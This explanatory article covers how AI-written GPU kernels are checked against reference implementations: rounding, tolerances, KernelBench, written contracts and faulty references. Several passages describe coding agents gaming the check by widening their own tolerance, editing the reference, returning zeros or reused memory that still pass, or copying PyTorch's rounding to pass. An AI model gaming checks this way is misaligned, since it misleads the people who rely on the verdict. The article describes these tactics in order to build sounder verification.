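# Checking AI-written GPU kernels against a fixed reference implementation

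## What does it mean to judge a generated kernel against a reference?

A graphics processor, or GPU, does arithmetic on thousands of threads at once. A kernel is a program that runs across those threads and computes one operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax (which turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to one), or a few operations fused together. Neural networks consist largely of such operations. Programmers who use PyTorch, a popular Python library for neural networks, seldom see a kernel because the library picks and launches a ready-made one for each operation.

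A newly invented operation has no ready-made kernel. PyTorch can still compute it as a chain of existing kernels, but each kernel reads its data from slow memory and writes its results back there, so the new operation may run several times slower than the old one it was meant to outperform. Making it fast requires a new kernel, which takes experts a long time to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that five years passed between the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and FlashAttention, a kernel that made its central operation fast. A version of FlashAttention for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs then took two years from the release of the hardware.

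This has led to interest in having language models write kernels. A coding agent (a language model together with software that runs what the model writes) starts from a slow version of the operation and writes a kernel to replace it. The software compiles the kernel, runs it on some test inputs, compares its outputs with those of the slow version and, if they agree, measures its speed. It sends compiler errors, mismatches and timings back to the model, which revises its code. Ouyang and colleagues gave several models ten such turns. DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's for 36% of tasks that combine a few operations in a single attempt, and for 72% within ten turns. Almost all the remaining failures were kernels that ran but returned wrong numbers, probably because a mismatch provides less information about what to fix than a compiler error does.

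The *candidate* is the generated kernel being judged, and the *reference* is the slower, trusted implementation whose output counts as correct. The *harness* is the code that builds the inputs, runs both programs and records the verdict. A candidate's speed matters only once it has passed the comparison with the reference, because a kernel can be fast by skipping the work. The agent system described in *AutoKernel* (2026) therefore puts every kernel through five stages of correctness checks before timing it.

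### Where the right answer comes from

Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether a program's output is acceptable. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a given year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs to know that 1900 was not a leap year to judge the answer. This is easy for leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is too much work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

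Kernel outputs are especially hard to check by hand. One KernelBench task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, and the result has 65,536 entries, each the sum of 131,072 products. A tester can check properties that any correct output must have, such as each row of a softmax summing to one, but many wrong outputs have them too.

Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and looks for disagreements. According to *Intramorphic Testing* (2022), a mismatch indicates a bug in at least one of the two, but it does not show which one. When testers judge a candidate against a reference, they stipulate that the reference is right, so any disagreement beyond the permitted amount counts against the candidate. Mughal and Bilal argue that how much to trust the result depends on how independent the second program is. They rank a separately developed reference above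 a comparison among existing implementations, and they rank last a vote among several versions written by the same language model, which may all contain the same mistake. Their ranking is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates.

A simple implementation makes a good reference, even if it is slow. A few lines of PyTorch, or three nested loops, are short enough for a person to read and confirm as correct. The typical bugs in fast kernels come from splitting the work into tiles, sharing memory between threads, synchronising those threads and reducing precision, and a simple implementation can avoid most of these techniques. It also returns an answer for any valid input, so the harness can generate as many test cases as it has time to run. It usually exists already, because the researcher who wants the kernel wrote it as a prototype. *CUDA-L2* (2025), on agents that write 16-bit matrix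 multiplication kernels, uses an ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication on the CPU as its reference, which is extremely slow by GPU standards.

No general procedure can decide whether a candidate kernel and its reference agree on every input. Ouyang and colleagues explain that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be undecidable. It may still be possible to prove agreement for particular kernels, but the usual practice is to run both programs on a handful of random inputs and compare the outputs.

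### Why the bits differ

The obvious comparison would ask for identical outputs. It fails because computers round.

A floating-point number holds a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. The 32-bit format fp32 has 24 significant bits, about seven decimal digits. Two 16-bit formats halve the memory traffic. The first, fp16, has 11 significant bits. The second, bf16, has only 8 but covers roughly the same range of magnitudes as fp32. Rounding a real number z to the nearest number in a format gives z(1 + ε), where |ε| is at most the *unit roundoff* u, the largest relative error of one rounding. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) lists u as 2^-24 for fp32, 2^-11 for fp16 and 2^-8 for bf16, except for subnormal numbers, the smallest in each format. A single rounding to bf16 can therefore change a value by nearly 0.4%.

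TF32 is a mode of computing in which programs store numbers as fp32, but the GPU's matrix units use only the first ten bits of the fraction, as many as fp16 has. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), by default this mode is off for matrix products and on for convolutions. A reference that looks like fp32 may therefore do some of its arithmetic on much less precise inputs.

Rounding makes addition depend on order. Take the numbers 256, 1 and 1 in bf16. Between 256 and 512 the format has room only for even numbers, so 256 + 1 = 257 falls halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties sends it back to 256. Adding the second 1 has the same result:

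- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Neither order contains a programming error. The same thing happens in fp32 with 16,777,216 in place of 256, so a wider format reduces the effect but does not remove it.

To compute a long sum, a GPU kernel has to add the terms in some order. It splits them among many threads and then combines the threads' partial sums. How the sum is split is one of the main things a programmer or agent can change to make the kernel faster. Shi leaves the order of summation, the division into tiles and the use of fused multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition with one rounding instead of two) to the implementer, and concludes that these freedoms make bit-exact testing impossible. PyTorch does not promise identical bits for its own operations either. Its results may differ between releases and between CPU and GPU, and the first matrix in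 a batch of products may differ from the same product computed alone, so a bit-exact test against PyTorch could reject PyTorch's own results.

Exact equality still makes sense in some cases. *CUDA-L2* describes a test that fills the input matrices with random zeros and ones. Every partial sum is then a whole number, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as the sums stay small enough for the format to hold them exactly. *AutoKernel* requires bitwise identical outputs from three runs of the *same* kernel on the same input. Interference between threads tends to change the output from run to run, so this test can detect it without knowing the correct answer. Neither test establishes how close a candidate must come to its reference on ordinary numbers.

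### The usual rule

For that, nearly everyone uses one inequality. Let x be an entry of one output and y the corresponding entry of the other. The pair passes if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

and the whole comparison passes only if every pair does. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance in proportion to the size of y. The function that performs this test in PyTorch, as PyTorch's *torch.allclose* documents it, has the defaults rtol = 10^-5 and atol = 10^-8.

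Three pairs of numbers from PyTorch's own examples show how the relative and absolute parts work under those defaults. With x = 10,000 and y = 10,000.1, the difference is 0.1 and the allowance is just over 0.1, nearly all of it from the relative part, so the pair passes. With x = 10^-7 and y = 10^-8, the difference is 9 × 10^-8 and the allowance is about 10^-8, so the pair fails. With x = 10^-8 and y = 10^-9, the difference is 9 × 10^-9 and the allowance is still about 10^-8, so the pair passes even though x is again ten times y. The rule limits relative error for large values, but two values well below atol pass however large their relative difference.

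Whether the two answers from the bf16 sum count as matching depends on the tolerances. With y = 258, x = 256 and both tolerances at 10^-2, the allowance is 0.01 + 2.58 = 2.59, so the difference of 2 passes. PyTorch also has a comparison function meant for tests, whose default tolerances depend on the number format. drisspg (2025) tabulates these defaults and explains that they allow only for rounding error. For this pair, the bf16 defaults permit a difference of about 4.1, so it passes, but the fp32 defaults permit only about 0.0003, so it fails. Choosing a tolerance therefore means assuming where, and how coarsely, a correct kernel may round.

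### KernelBench

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is the standard application of the rule. It has 250 PyTorch tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences that a good kernel might fuse (level 2) and 50 complete networks (level 3). Each task contains a reference class named Model and a function that generates random input tensors of a set shape. The agent must return a class named ModelNew that does the same computation with its own kernels. The harness runs both classes on five sets of random inputs and counts the candidate as correct only if the outputs agree within tolerance on all five. KernelBench leaves out operations such as dropout, which draws its own random numbers, so that the reference always returns the same output for the same input.

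*KernelBench* checks each generated kernel on five inputs of a fixed shape. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement, the shapes are fixed because the aim is cheap, specialised kernels, which need not work for other shapes, and the number of inputs is five because more would slow the evaluation down. Ouyang and colleagues tested that number by running 100 generated kernels on up to 100 inputs each. Seventeen kernels failed to compile, ten crashed, four returned outputs of the wrong shape, 19 gave wrong values on every input, and 50 passed on every input. None passed on some inputs and failed on others, so the extra 95 inputs changed no verdict for these kernels. But each kernel's inputs all came from the same generator and had the same shapes, so the experiment cannot reveal faults that such inputs never trigger.

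The tolerance has changed over time, so anyone comparing results needs to know which version applied. The announcement sets both atol and rtol to 10^-2, which it describes as generous, to leave room for changes of precision and alternative algorithms. A copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* says that all reported results were in fp32 and that support for fp16 and bf16 came later. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes the later code, which sets the tolerance by floating-point format. In both versions atol equals rtol.

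| Format | Unit roundoff u | Default rtol of PyTorch's test function | KernelBench, original | KernelBench, later code | Later rtol, in multiples of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2^-24 ≈ 6 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 10^-2 | 10^-4 | about 1,700 |
| fp16 | 2^-11 ≈ 5 × 10^-4 | 10^-3 | no reported results | 10^-2 | about 20 |
| bf16 | 2^-8 ≈ 4 × 10^-3 | 1.6 × 10^-2 | no reported results | 10^-2 | about 2.6 |

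For fp32, the original tolerance of 10^-2 was about 168,000 unit roundoffs, loose enough for a candidate to do much of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format and still pass. For bf16, KernelBench's relative tolerance is rather strict, tighter than PyTorch's default, but its absolute tolerance is a thousand times larger than the 10^-5 that PyTorch's test function uses for all three formats. A large absolute tolerance lets small outputs pass even when their relative errors are large. The quoted code passes the reference's output to the comparison first and the candidate's second, so the relative allowance scales with the candidate's value, though this rarely matters at one per cent.

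Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision that enlarged many problems and repaired tasks whose outputs were close to zero or hardly varied with the input. The revision also offers a wider choice of input distributions, but users must switch them on. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a version in a UK government collection of AI evaluations, still uses the five-draw procedure by default.

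Models have improved a great deal. GPT-4o's original score was 30% of level-1 tasks correct, according to Inspect Evals. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found GPT-5.6 correct on 91.1% of 56 level-1 problems. The later study used different conditions, including bf16 and the kernel language Triton, and left out four problems on which an output of all zeros passes the check, but these differences don't explain a gap of that size. The best open model in the same study reached 30.4%, though the open models tested were small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

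This progress makes the comparison against the reference more important. Of the 100 kernels in the 2025 experiment, 27 failed to compile or crashed, and those failures are obvious without a reference. None of GPT-5.6's kernels failed to compile. When the code nearly always compiles, the remaining faults are mostly wrong numbers, and detecting those requires the comparison.

### Two ways to be wrong

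A check of this kind can err in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a wrong kernel that passes. With both tolerances at 10^-2, for example, a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct output is as small as 0.002. A *false rejection* (also called a false alarm) is a correct kernel that fails. For example, a kernel whose contract permits summing in bf16 may return 256 instead of 258 and fail a tolerance meant for fp32. Both errors happen in practice. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that the KernelBench check at its original tolerance passes many kernels with deliberate faults, and that a harsher testing recipe from another paper fails correct ones.

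With the inputs held fixed, loosening the tolerance can only reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances, and tightening it does the reverse. Which error matters more depends on how the verdict is used. Du and colleagues note that such verdicts are now used to rank models in public, choose kernels for production experiments, and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts. A false rejection discards a correct kernel, and in training it also teaches the model to avoid a correct method. A false acceptance in training teaches the model to write kernels that pass the check, even if they don't work.

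False acceptances are a bigger problem than their rate suggests when an agent searches through many kernels. Suppose the check passes each wrong kernel with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and the agent produces 200 wrong kernels during its search. On average two of them will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The agent then keeps the fastest kernel that passed, and a kernel that skips part of the work is often the fastest.

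Whether a verdict is reliable under this pressure depends on the *contract*, the written statement of what the kernel must compute, on which inputs, to what accuracy, and how the harness measures this. The agent may read the contract but must not be able to change it, since an agent that can widen its own tolerance can pass with any kernel. Both kinds of error can come from any of four parts of the contract. The reference may be wrong, or less accurate than the candidate. The tolerance may suit only one format or one size of output. The inputs may never reach the faulty code. The stopping rule, which in KernelBench is five agreements in a row, may end the testing too early, or run so many trials that a correct kernel fails one by chance.

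## What should the contract state, and which computation counts as the right answer?

Most kernels have no written contract. The documentation gives a name and perhaps a number format, and everyone who uses or tests the kernel assumes the rest. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, illustrates the trouble this causes with the description "supports FP8". FP8 stands for two 8-bit floating-point formats, E4M3 and E5M2, which divide their bits differently between exponent and fraction. All of these kernels fit the description:

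- A kernel that takes E4M3 inputs, adds in fp16 and returns E4M3.
- A kernel that takes E5M2 inputs, adds in fp32 and returns bf16.
- A kernel that takes E4M3 inputs, adds in fp32 and returns E4M3, but silently switches to bf16 for shapes that do not fit its tiles.
- An attention kernel that takes either format, computes its softmax in fp32 and returns E4M3.

According to Veit, no two of the four agree to better than about 10^-2. A benchmark that compares them at a tolerance of 10^-5 will report three of them as faulty, although each fits its description. Veit uses the term *claim-scope gap* for the decisions that affect a kernel's numerical results but appear in neither its interface nor its tests. Hardware vendors benefit from the gap because they can change how a kernel adds or rounds without breaking any published claim. A coding agent scored on speed also benefits, because it can choose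 the fastest precision for a sum if no rule fixes one.

### The eight parts

Veit proposes a written contract with eight parts. The *identifier* is a name that test records can refer to. The *scope* lists the operations covered. The *precondition* limits the software version and the formats, shapes and range of values of the inputs. The *postcondition* is the relation that must hold between the kernel's output and the reference for every permitted input. The *tolerance* is the difference allowed in that relation, and the *reference oracle* is the computation that defines the right answer. The *measurement protocol* gives the test procedure, including how to generate inputs, how many to use and when a kernel passes. The *violation signature* is the pattern of errors that distinguishes a breach of this contract from other faults, such as agreement that breaks down only for inputs above 2^12.

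Veit writes three contracts for FlashAttention-3, the version for Hopper GPUs: one for accuracy, one for supported shapes and one for repeatability. They are separate because a kernel can violate one and still meet the others. A kernel that adds partial sums in whatever order its threads finish may be accurate and still return different bits on each run. Another may return the same wrong numbers every time for a size it does not support.

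The accuracy contract sets a relative tolerance of 10^-3 for bf16 inputs but does not specify the output format. If the kernel stores its output in bf16, rounding alone can introduce a relative error of almost 4 × 10^-3, so even a kernel with no other error would fail. If it stores fp32, the tolerance may be achievable.

Some benchmarks already use part of this scheme. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes each task in a machine-readable file called a Definition. The file lists the input dimensions, marks each as constant or variable, gives the input and output formats, and includes a plain PyTorch function as the only specification of what the operation computes. FlashInfer-Bench's *bring your own kernel* calls the Definition the operator's contract and specifies a reference that is correct but not necessarily fast. A Definition cannot include optional inputs or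 behaviour switches, so an operation that should behave differently needs a new one. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) extends the format to 235 problems, often with around 16 sets of shapes each.

These files specify the operation and the shapes, but the accuracy rules are in the benchmark's checking code and can differ between operators. *ForgeKernel* (2026) takes each operator's test from the library or benchmark that the operator came from. Its matrix products must meet an aggregate criterion, while its attention gradients must stay within a bound relative to the largest value. Both tests may be sensible, but "correct" then means different things for different kernels in such a collection.

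### A contract for softmax

The contract for softmax is simple enough to write out in full. The one below covers a bf16 matrix X with R rows and N columns, and P stands for the right answer. The size limits and the number of tests are examples.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SOFTMAX-ROW-BF16, version 1 |
| Scope | Softmax along each row of a matrix, forward pass only |
| Precondition | X is a contiguous bf16 matrix with 1 to 65,536 rows and 1 to 8,192 columns. Entries may have any bf16 value, including NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation), +∞ and −∞. |
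| Postcondition | The kernel returns a bf16 matrix Y of the same shape. Y is NaN exactly where P is NaN, and within tolerance of P everywhere else. X keeps every bit. Y shares no memory with X or with any earlier output. Repeated calls with the same X on the same GPU and software version return identical bits. Any other shape or format raises an error. |
| Tolerance | Y may differ from P by at most 10^-30 + 5 × 10^-3 · P. The kernel may round to fp32 at each step of the calculation and to bf16 once, when it stores Y. |
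| Reference oracle | In float64, from the same bf16 entries: let m be the largest entry in the row. Then P for entry x is exp(x − m) divided by the sum of exp(x' − m) over all entries x' of the row. |
| Measurement protocol | Use 1, 2, 1,000, 1,024, 1,025 and 8,192 columns, each with 1 and 257 rows. For each shape, test 20 seeded draws from a normal distribution, the same draws plus 100, and copies with NaN, +∞ and −∞ at known places. Call the kernel three times per input. One failure rejects it. |
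| Violation signature | NaN only in rows with entries above 88: the kernel does not subtract m. Errors only when N is not a multiple of the tile width: the kernel mishandles the end of the row. Different bits between calls: threads interfere with each other. |

The tolerance depends on where the kernel may round. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) bounded the relative error of each output of this formula by (n + 2 + 2(x_max − x_min))u plus much smaller terms, where n is the row length and u is the unit roundoff. For 8,192 entries that span a range of 70, the bound in fp32 arithmetic is about 5 × 10^-4. Storing the result in bf16 adds up to 3.9 × 10^-3. The contract rounds the total up to 5 × 10^-3 because GPU exponentials can be less accurate than the analysis assumes. Entries more than 70 below the largest produce outputs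 under 10^-30, which the absolute tolerance covers.

If the kernel added the row in bf16 instead, the same formula would give a bound above 3,000%, which excludes nothing. So the contract has to specify the sum's precision before anyone can derive a useful tolerance. The absolute part of the tolerance also has to be tiny, because the largest output for a typical row of 8,192 normal draws is only around 0.003.

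Subtracting m makes no difference mathematically, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. But it prevents overflow, which occurs when x exceeds about 11 for e^x in fp16, or about 88.7 in bf16 and fp32. Blanchard and colleagues took 2,500 rows from a small network that classifies handwritten digits and computed the logarithm of each row's sum of exponentials in simulated fp16. Subtracting m reduced the number of rows that overflowed from 475 to zero. The protocol includes draws with 100 added to test whether a kernel omits the subtraction in fp32.

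#### NaN and infinity

The reference formula determines what happens to special values. A NaN or +∞ anywhere in a row turns the whole row into NaN, because the sum in the denominator becomes NaN. An entry of −∞, which attention code uses to hide a position, gives exactly 0 if the row's other entries are finite. A row that contains only −∞ gives NaN, since −∞ minus −∞ is undefined. An owner who prefers zeros for such a row must change the reference to match.

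Published harnesses disagree about how to check NaNs and infinities. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, put them into the input and require the output's non-finite values to match the reference's in position and sign. Xing and colleagues reject any output that contains a NaN or an infinity. A kernel that correctly returns NaN for a row containing a NaN passes the first check but would fail the second.

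Shah and Shrestha concede that their inputs test behaviour that a kernel's author may never have meant to support. They reply that each kernel they tested was offered as a replacement for a PyTorch module, so if the module returns NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the behaviour has changed, even if someone considers the change an improvement. This argument holds for a drop-in replacement. If a kernel will only receive finite numbers, the stricter rule is reasonable and catches overflow, but the precondition should then exclude NaN and infinity from the inputs.

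#### Repeatability and memory

Veit distinguishes kernels that return identical bits on every run, kernels whose results repeat within a tolerance, and kernels with no guarantee. The softmax contract requires identical bits on every run because a kernel can add each row in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Other operations slow down more. Veit cites a measurement in which making gradients repeatable reduced FlashAttention-3's throughput by up to 37.9%, so an owner should require repeatable gradients only where someone needs them. The softmax contract doesn't require identical bits across different shapes, since the kernel may split the work differently when the number of rows changes.

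The ban on modifying X protects the comparison as well as the user. If the harness passes the same tensor to both programs and runs the candidate first, the candidate could overwrite X with zeros and return 1/N everywhere. The reference would then compute the softmax of a row of zeros, which is also 1/N, and the outputs would match. The harness should give each program its own copy and check afterwards that the candidate's copy has not changed.

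The contract should also forbid a kernel from overwriting results it returned earlier. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix-product kernel that returned the same storage on every call, so a later call could overwrite an earlier result. Its recorded speedup of 4.04 came from this reuse. Programmers sometimes want a softmax that overwrites its input to save memory, but such a kernel needs a different contract.

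### Choosing the reference

The softmax contract uses a float64 calculation as its reference. Float64 has 53 significant bits, more than twice as many as fp32, so its rounding errors are usually negligible compared with the kernel's. Veit recommends float64 wherever the extra computation is acceptable, and otherwise the highest precision available on the same hardware, with a note that the tolerance then depends on that hardware. Shi checked float64 references for a range of operators against 100-digit arithmetic. The largest discrepancy in a reference value was about 3 × 10^-5 of the small allowance Shi had reserved for it.

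A float64 reference must start from the same rounded inputs as the kernel. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change an input by up to 0.0625 and its exponential by about 6%. If the harness generates fp32 inputs and passes them to the reference but passes bf16 copies to the candidate, a correct softmax can appear to be wrong by about 6%.

For complicated operations, a plain loop and a fast kernel may have little in common, which makes a mismatch hard to trace. Shah and Shrestha handled this with a series of references for their kernel, which computes gradients for a family of recurrent models. They began with a float64 loop that processes one token at a time, then checked a chunked version against it, a float64 PyTorch version against the chunked one, and finally the GPU kernel.

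#### The PyTorch operator in the kernel's own format

Treating the existing PyTorch operator's bf16 output as correct is easier because it needs no new code, and it compares the kernel with what users have now. But the operator makes its own rounding errors, which can be larger than the kernel's.

Shi gives an example from RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by the square root of its mean square. For one element of the gradient in bf16, the values were:

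| Computation | Value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Float64 | 0.00146491 | |
| Kernel from the Liger library | 0.00146484 | 0.005% |
| PyTorch in bf16 | 0.0018158 | 24% |

With PyTorch as the reference, the nearly exact kernel appears wrong, because their outputs differ by 3.5 × 10^-4 and PyTorch's default bf16 tolerances allow only about 4 × 10^-5 here. Those defaults rejected the correct kernel in all 80 runs of each 16-bit RMSNorm configuration that Shi tested. PyTorch operations in bf16 generally round each intermediate tensor when they store it, whereas a typical fused normalisation kernel converts its inputs to fp32, adds in fp32 and rounds once at the end. An agent whose kernel is rejected this way can pass by copying PyTorch's intermediate rounding, which makes the kernel less accurate.

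#### A second hardware stack

Another option is to run the same operation on another manufacturer's hardware with that manufacturer's libraries, which helps find faults specific to one platform. Veit cites a study by Wen and colleagues that ran 87,840 variants of neural networks on five accelerators and compared the results with those from an NVIDIA H200. The outputs agreed for 99.8% of the models on an AMD chip, 99.6% on Intel, 94.9% on Huawei and 85.9% on Apple.

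But the baseline can be faulty. Wen and colleagues found faulty operators on all five platforms, including one on the NVIDIA chip that served as the baseline. Comparing two platforms also doesn't measure how accurate either one is. Veit multiplied random 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in fp32 on an AMD and an NVIDIA GPU and compared each result with float64. Both had errors of up to about 5 × 10^-3, with almost the same distribution. A second stack is therefore a good extra check for a kernel that must run on several platforms, but it is a poor definition of the right answer.

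#### An algebraic property

Some properties hold for every correct output and can be checked without reference values. The entries of a softmax row sum to one, and adding the same constant to every entry of the input leaves the output unchanged. The sum can also help identify the bug. Agarwal and colleagues found a softmax kernel whose rows summed to exactly 384. Each row had 393,216 entries, and the kernel had normalised each piece of 1,024 entries separately, giving 384 pieces that each summed to one.

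In floating point such properties hold only approximately, and Veit insists that a contract must state the allowed error for each. A test that adds a constant to every entry of a softmax row should also use only constants that it can add without rounding. For example, the softmax of a bf16 row with the entries 0 and 0.5 is about 0.38 and 0.62. Adding 256 to both entries should change nothing, but bf16 cannot represent 256.5 and rounds it to 256. The entries are then equal, so a correct kernel returns 0.5 and 0.5 and fails the test.

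These two properties also do not determine the answer. If N is a power of two, a kernel that returns 1/N everywhere satisfies both exactly. Property checks work best alongside a numerical reference, where they can catch errors that a loose tolerance would miss.

### Precision plans, accuracy and parity

Even a float64 reference doesn't determine how far a correct kernel may depart from it. For example, a kernel may return 256 for the earlier sum of 258 only if the contract permits adding in bf16. Shi calls the list of permitted roundings a *precision plan*. It specifies the format of every stored intermediate result and output, the format used to accumulate each sum, every conversion to a scaled low-precision format, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential.

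The plan leaves the order of addition and similar choices open, but it does not allow extra roundings. For example, a matrix kernel may split a long sum into parts if it keeps the partial sums in the planned format. If it stores them in bf16 to save memory, it rounds more often than the plan allows, and the owner must either add those roundings to the plan or treat the kernel as incorrect.

A plan that is too strict rejects correct kernels, and one that is too permissive misses faults. Shi reports that during development, an overly strict plan treated a product as fp32 when the kernel legitimately computed it in bf16, which caused a false alarm until an audit found the error in the plan. The right plan can also depend on the use. For example, Liger's RMSNorm can apply its weights in either bf16 or fp32.

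Another choice is what the kernel's output should be close to. Under an *accuracy* contract, the target is the mathematical result, and the plan determines how much rounding error the kernel may add. Under a *parity* contract, the target is the output of a trusted implementation, including the effects of some of its roundings. The kernel may still add numbers in a different order, so its output need not match the trusted implementation's bit for bit.

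A kernel can fail to match a trusted implementation because the kernel is more accurate. Suppose an operation computes an intermediate value of 1.0038 and multiplies it by 100, so the exact answer is 100.38. A kernel that keeps the intermediate value in fp32 and rounds only the result to bf16 returns 100.5, the nearest bf16 number. A trusted implementation that rounds the intermediate value to bf16 first gets 1 and returns 100.

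The GEGLU kernel in the Liger library, which multiplies one part of its input by a smooth function of another, kept more precision in an intermediate value than the widely used model code from Hugging Face. In December 2025 Liger's maintainers merged pull request 986, a code change that added Hugging Face's rounding to the kernel. Shi ran the old and new versions on 80 inputs. Both passed the accuracy check every time, and the old version was more accurate than the Hugging Face reference. Under tolerances tuned against a PyTorch reference, however, the old version failed on all 80 inputs, while the new version passed on 74 and failed on six.

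So the old kernel was faulty only if Liger's contract required parity. Shi's parity check could not distinguish the versions either, because tiny permitted differences before the intermediate rounding can make a value round to either of two neighbouring numbers, and the check has to accept both. Parity is therefore harder to test than accuracy, at least with this method.

Parity makes sense when a kernel must replace existing code without changing a model's behaviour, for example when a team compares new training runs with old ones. A newly invented operation usually has only a prototype to match, and the prototype's rounding depends on how someone happened to write it, so accuracy is the better default. In the RMSNorm example, PyTorch's gradient was 24% off from the mathematical result, but a strict parity contract with PyTorch would make that gradient the target, and Liger's nearly exact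 kernel would miss it. Anyone who uses a bf16 PyTorch operator as the reference with a tight tolerance has chosen parity, even if unintentionally.

### When the reference itself is faulty

Besides rounding error, a reference can have ordinary bugs, either in its own code or in the code that sets it up.

Agarwal and colleagues encountered such a mistake in the set-up. PyTorch fills a convolution layer's weights with random numbers when a program creates the layer. If the harness does not reset the random seed immediately before creating the reference and again immediately before creating the candidate, the two layers receive different weights and compute different functions. This mistake made three convolution kernels that were correct to bf16 rounding appear to have errors of 140%.

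An error of about 141% suggests that the two outputs are unrelated, because unrelated random outputs that average zero and have the same typical size differ by √2 times that size. A harness can avoid the problem by resetting the seed each time or by copying the reference's weights into the candidate. In the same study, a lower limit of 10^-12 in the calculation of relative error made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10^11. Agarwal and colleagues traced ten such measurement errors in all, four of which they found by running a kernel already known to be correct through the whole pipeline.

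Shah and Shrestha found a mistake in one of their own references. They had written six kernels for a recurrent model and tested them with the verifier they had built to judge other people's kernels. A test that varies the shapes showed that one kernel, a fused block that includes a convolution, read the number of channels from its input without checking that the convolution's weights had the same number. The reference didn't check this either, so it accepted inputs for which the operation is undefined.

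They added the missing guard to two public functions and to the reference, which changed the kernel's result on the shape test from "failed" to "not applicable". Their rules do not count an input against a kernel if the reference cannot run on it. The shape test was not applicable to six of the seven kernels in this trial, so their statement that all seven passed is very little evidence of how the kernels handle varying shapes. They disclose this.

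### Amending the contract

Developers whose kernel was failing edited the reference, and the failure disappeared. The edit was legitimate because the reason for it did not depend on the kernel: a convolution of this type is undefined when its weights and input have different numbers of channels, whoever wrote the code. From the outside, though, the edit looks the same as an agent cheating by changing the reference.

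The contract is therefore fixed for the agent, but its owner can amend it. If the agent can show with a float64 calculation that the reference is 24% off, it should be able to report this. The existing contract applies until the owner decides. A good test of a proposed amendment is whether the reason for it would still hold if the candidate kernel that prompted it did not exist.

Each amendment to the contract needs a new version number, and the old version must remain available, because a verdict cannot be interpreted without the contract that produced it. Xing and colleagues keep each evaluation as an unchangeable record that links one Definition, one kernel and one set of inputs, and includes software and hardware details. They also publish frozen, versioned copies of their dataset so that others can cite and reproduce a result while the live leaderboard keeps changing. Veit proposes recording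 the contract version, kernel, hardware, input or its hash, observed error, tolerance and verdict for every test.

The owner must then judge earlier candidates again, because a ranking that mixes verdicts from before and after the change compares kernels by different standards. Shah and Shrestha applied KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2 to 2,638 generated kernels, and 93.7% passed. With the later tolerances, which are stricter for fp32, 84.6% passed, so about 240 kernels lost their "correct" verdict even though their code had not changed.

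When the contract changes, rejected candidates need to be judged again as well as accepted ones, because a kernel that the agent abandoned may pass against a corrected reference, as happened with the three convolutions. If only the tolerance has changed, the owner can apply the new one to saved outputs without rerunning any kernel. Saving only the largest error is not enough, because the allowed error differs from element to element. If the reference has changed, the owner must recompute the right answers, and if the inputs have changed, every candidate must run again.

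Written reasons matter because developers tend to loosen tolerances over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and estimated that developers had loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. Some of the loosening was surely justified, but loosening a tolerance is also the easiest way to make a failing test pass. Without a recorded reason, nobody can later tell a justified change from one made only to pass the test.

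A contract can also change without anyone editing it, when the software beneath it changes. Veit recommends repeating certain tests after every update of a GPU's compiler or libraries, such as those for the precision of sums, the order of addition and the treatment of NaN. Veit leaves open whether a softmax that gives different results after an update has broken its contract, changed in a documented way or acquired a new contract. The choice of reference partly answers this question. A float64 loop on the CPU does not change when the GPU's libraries do, so the owner can use it to check whether the kernel's results are still within tolerance after an update. A PyTorch operator on the GPU may change along with the kernel, so comparing the two may miss a change that affects both. An owner who uses such an operator as the reference should fix its version in the contract and treat every upgrade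 as an amendment.

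## Why does one fixed tolerance accept wrong kernels and reject right ones?

KernelBench applies one tolerance per number format to every task, from summing a row to running a whole network. For fp32, its later code sets both atol and rtol to 10^-4, which is far too loose for some tasks and too strict for others.

### Zeros pass as a softmax

The level-1 softmax task has a matrix of 4,096 rows with 393,216 entries each, and the harness draws every entry x at random from [0, 1). The correct output for an entry is e^x divided by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The numerator is less than e. Each of the 393,216 terms in the denominator is at least 1. Therefore

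output < e / 393,216 ≈ 7 × 10^-6.

A candidate that returns zero everywhere passes at every position, because its error equals the correct output, which is below 7 × 10^-6, and the tolerance is 10^-4. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) proves this for any inputs drawn from [0, 1), so testing more draws would not catch it.

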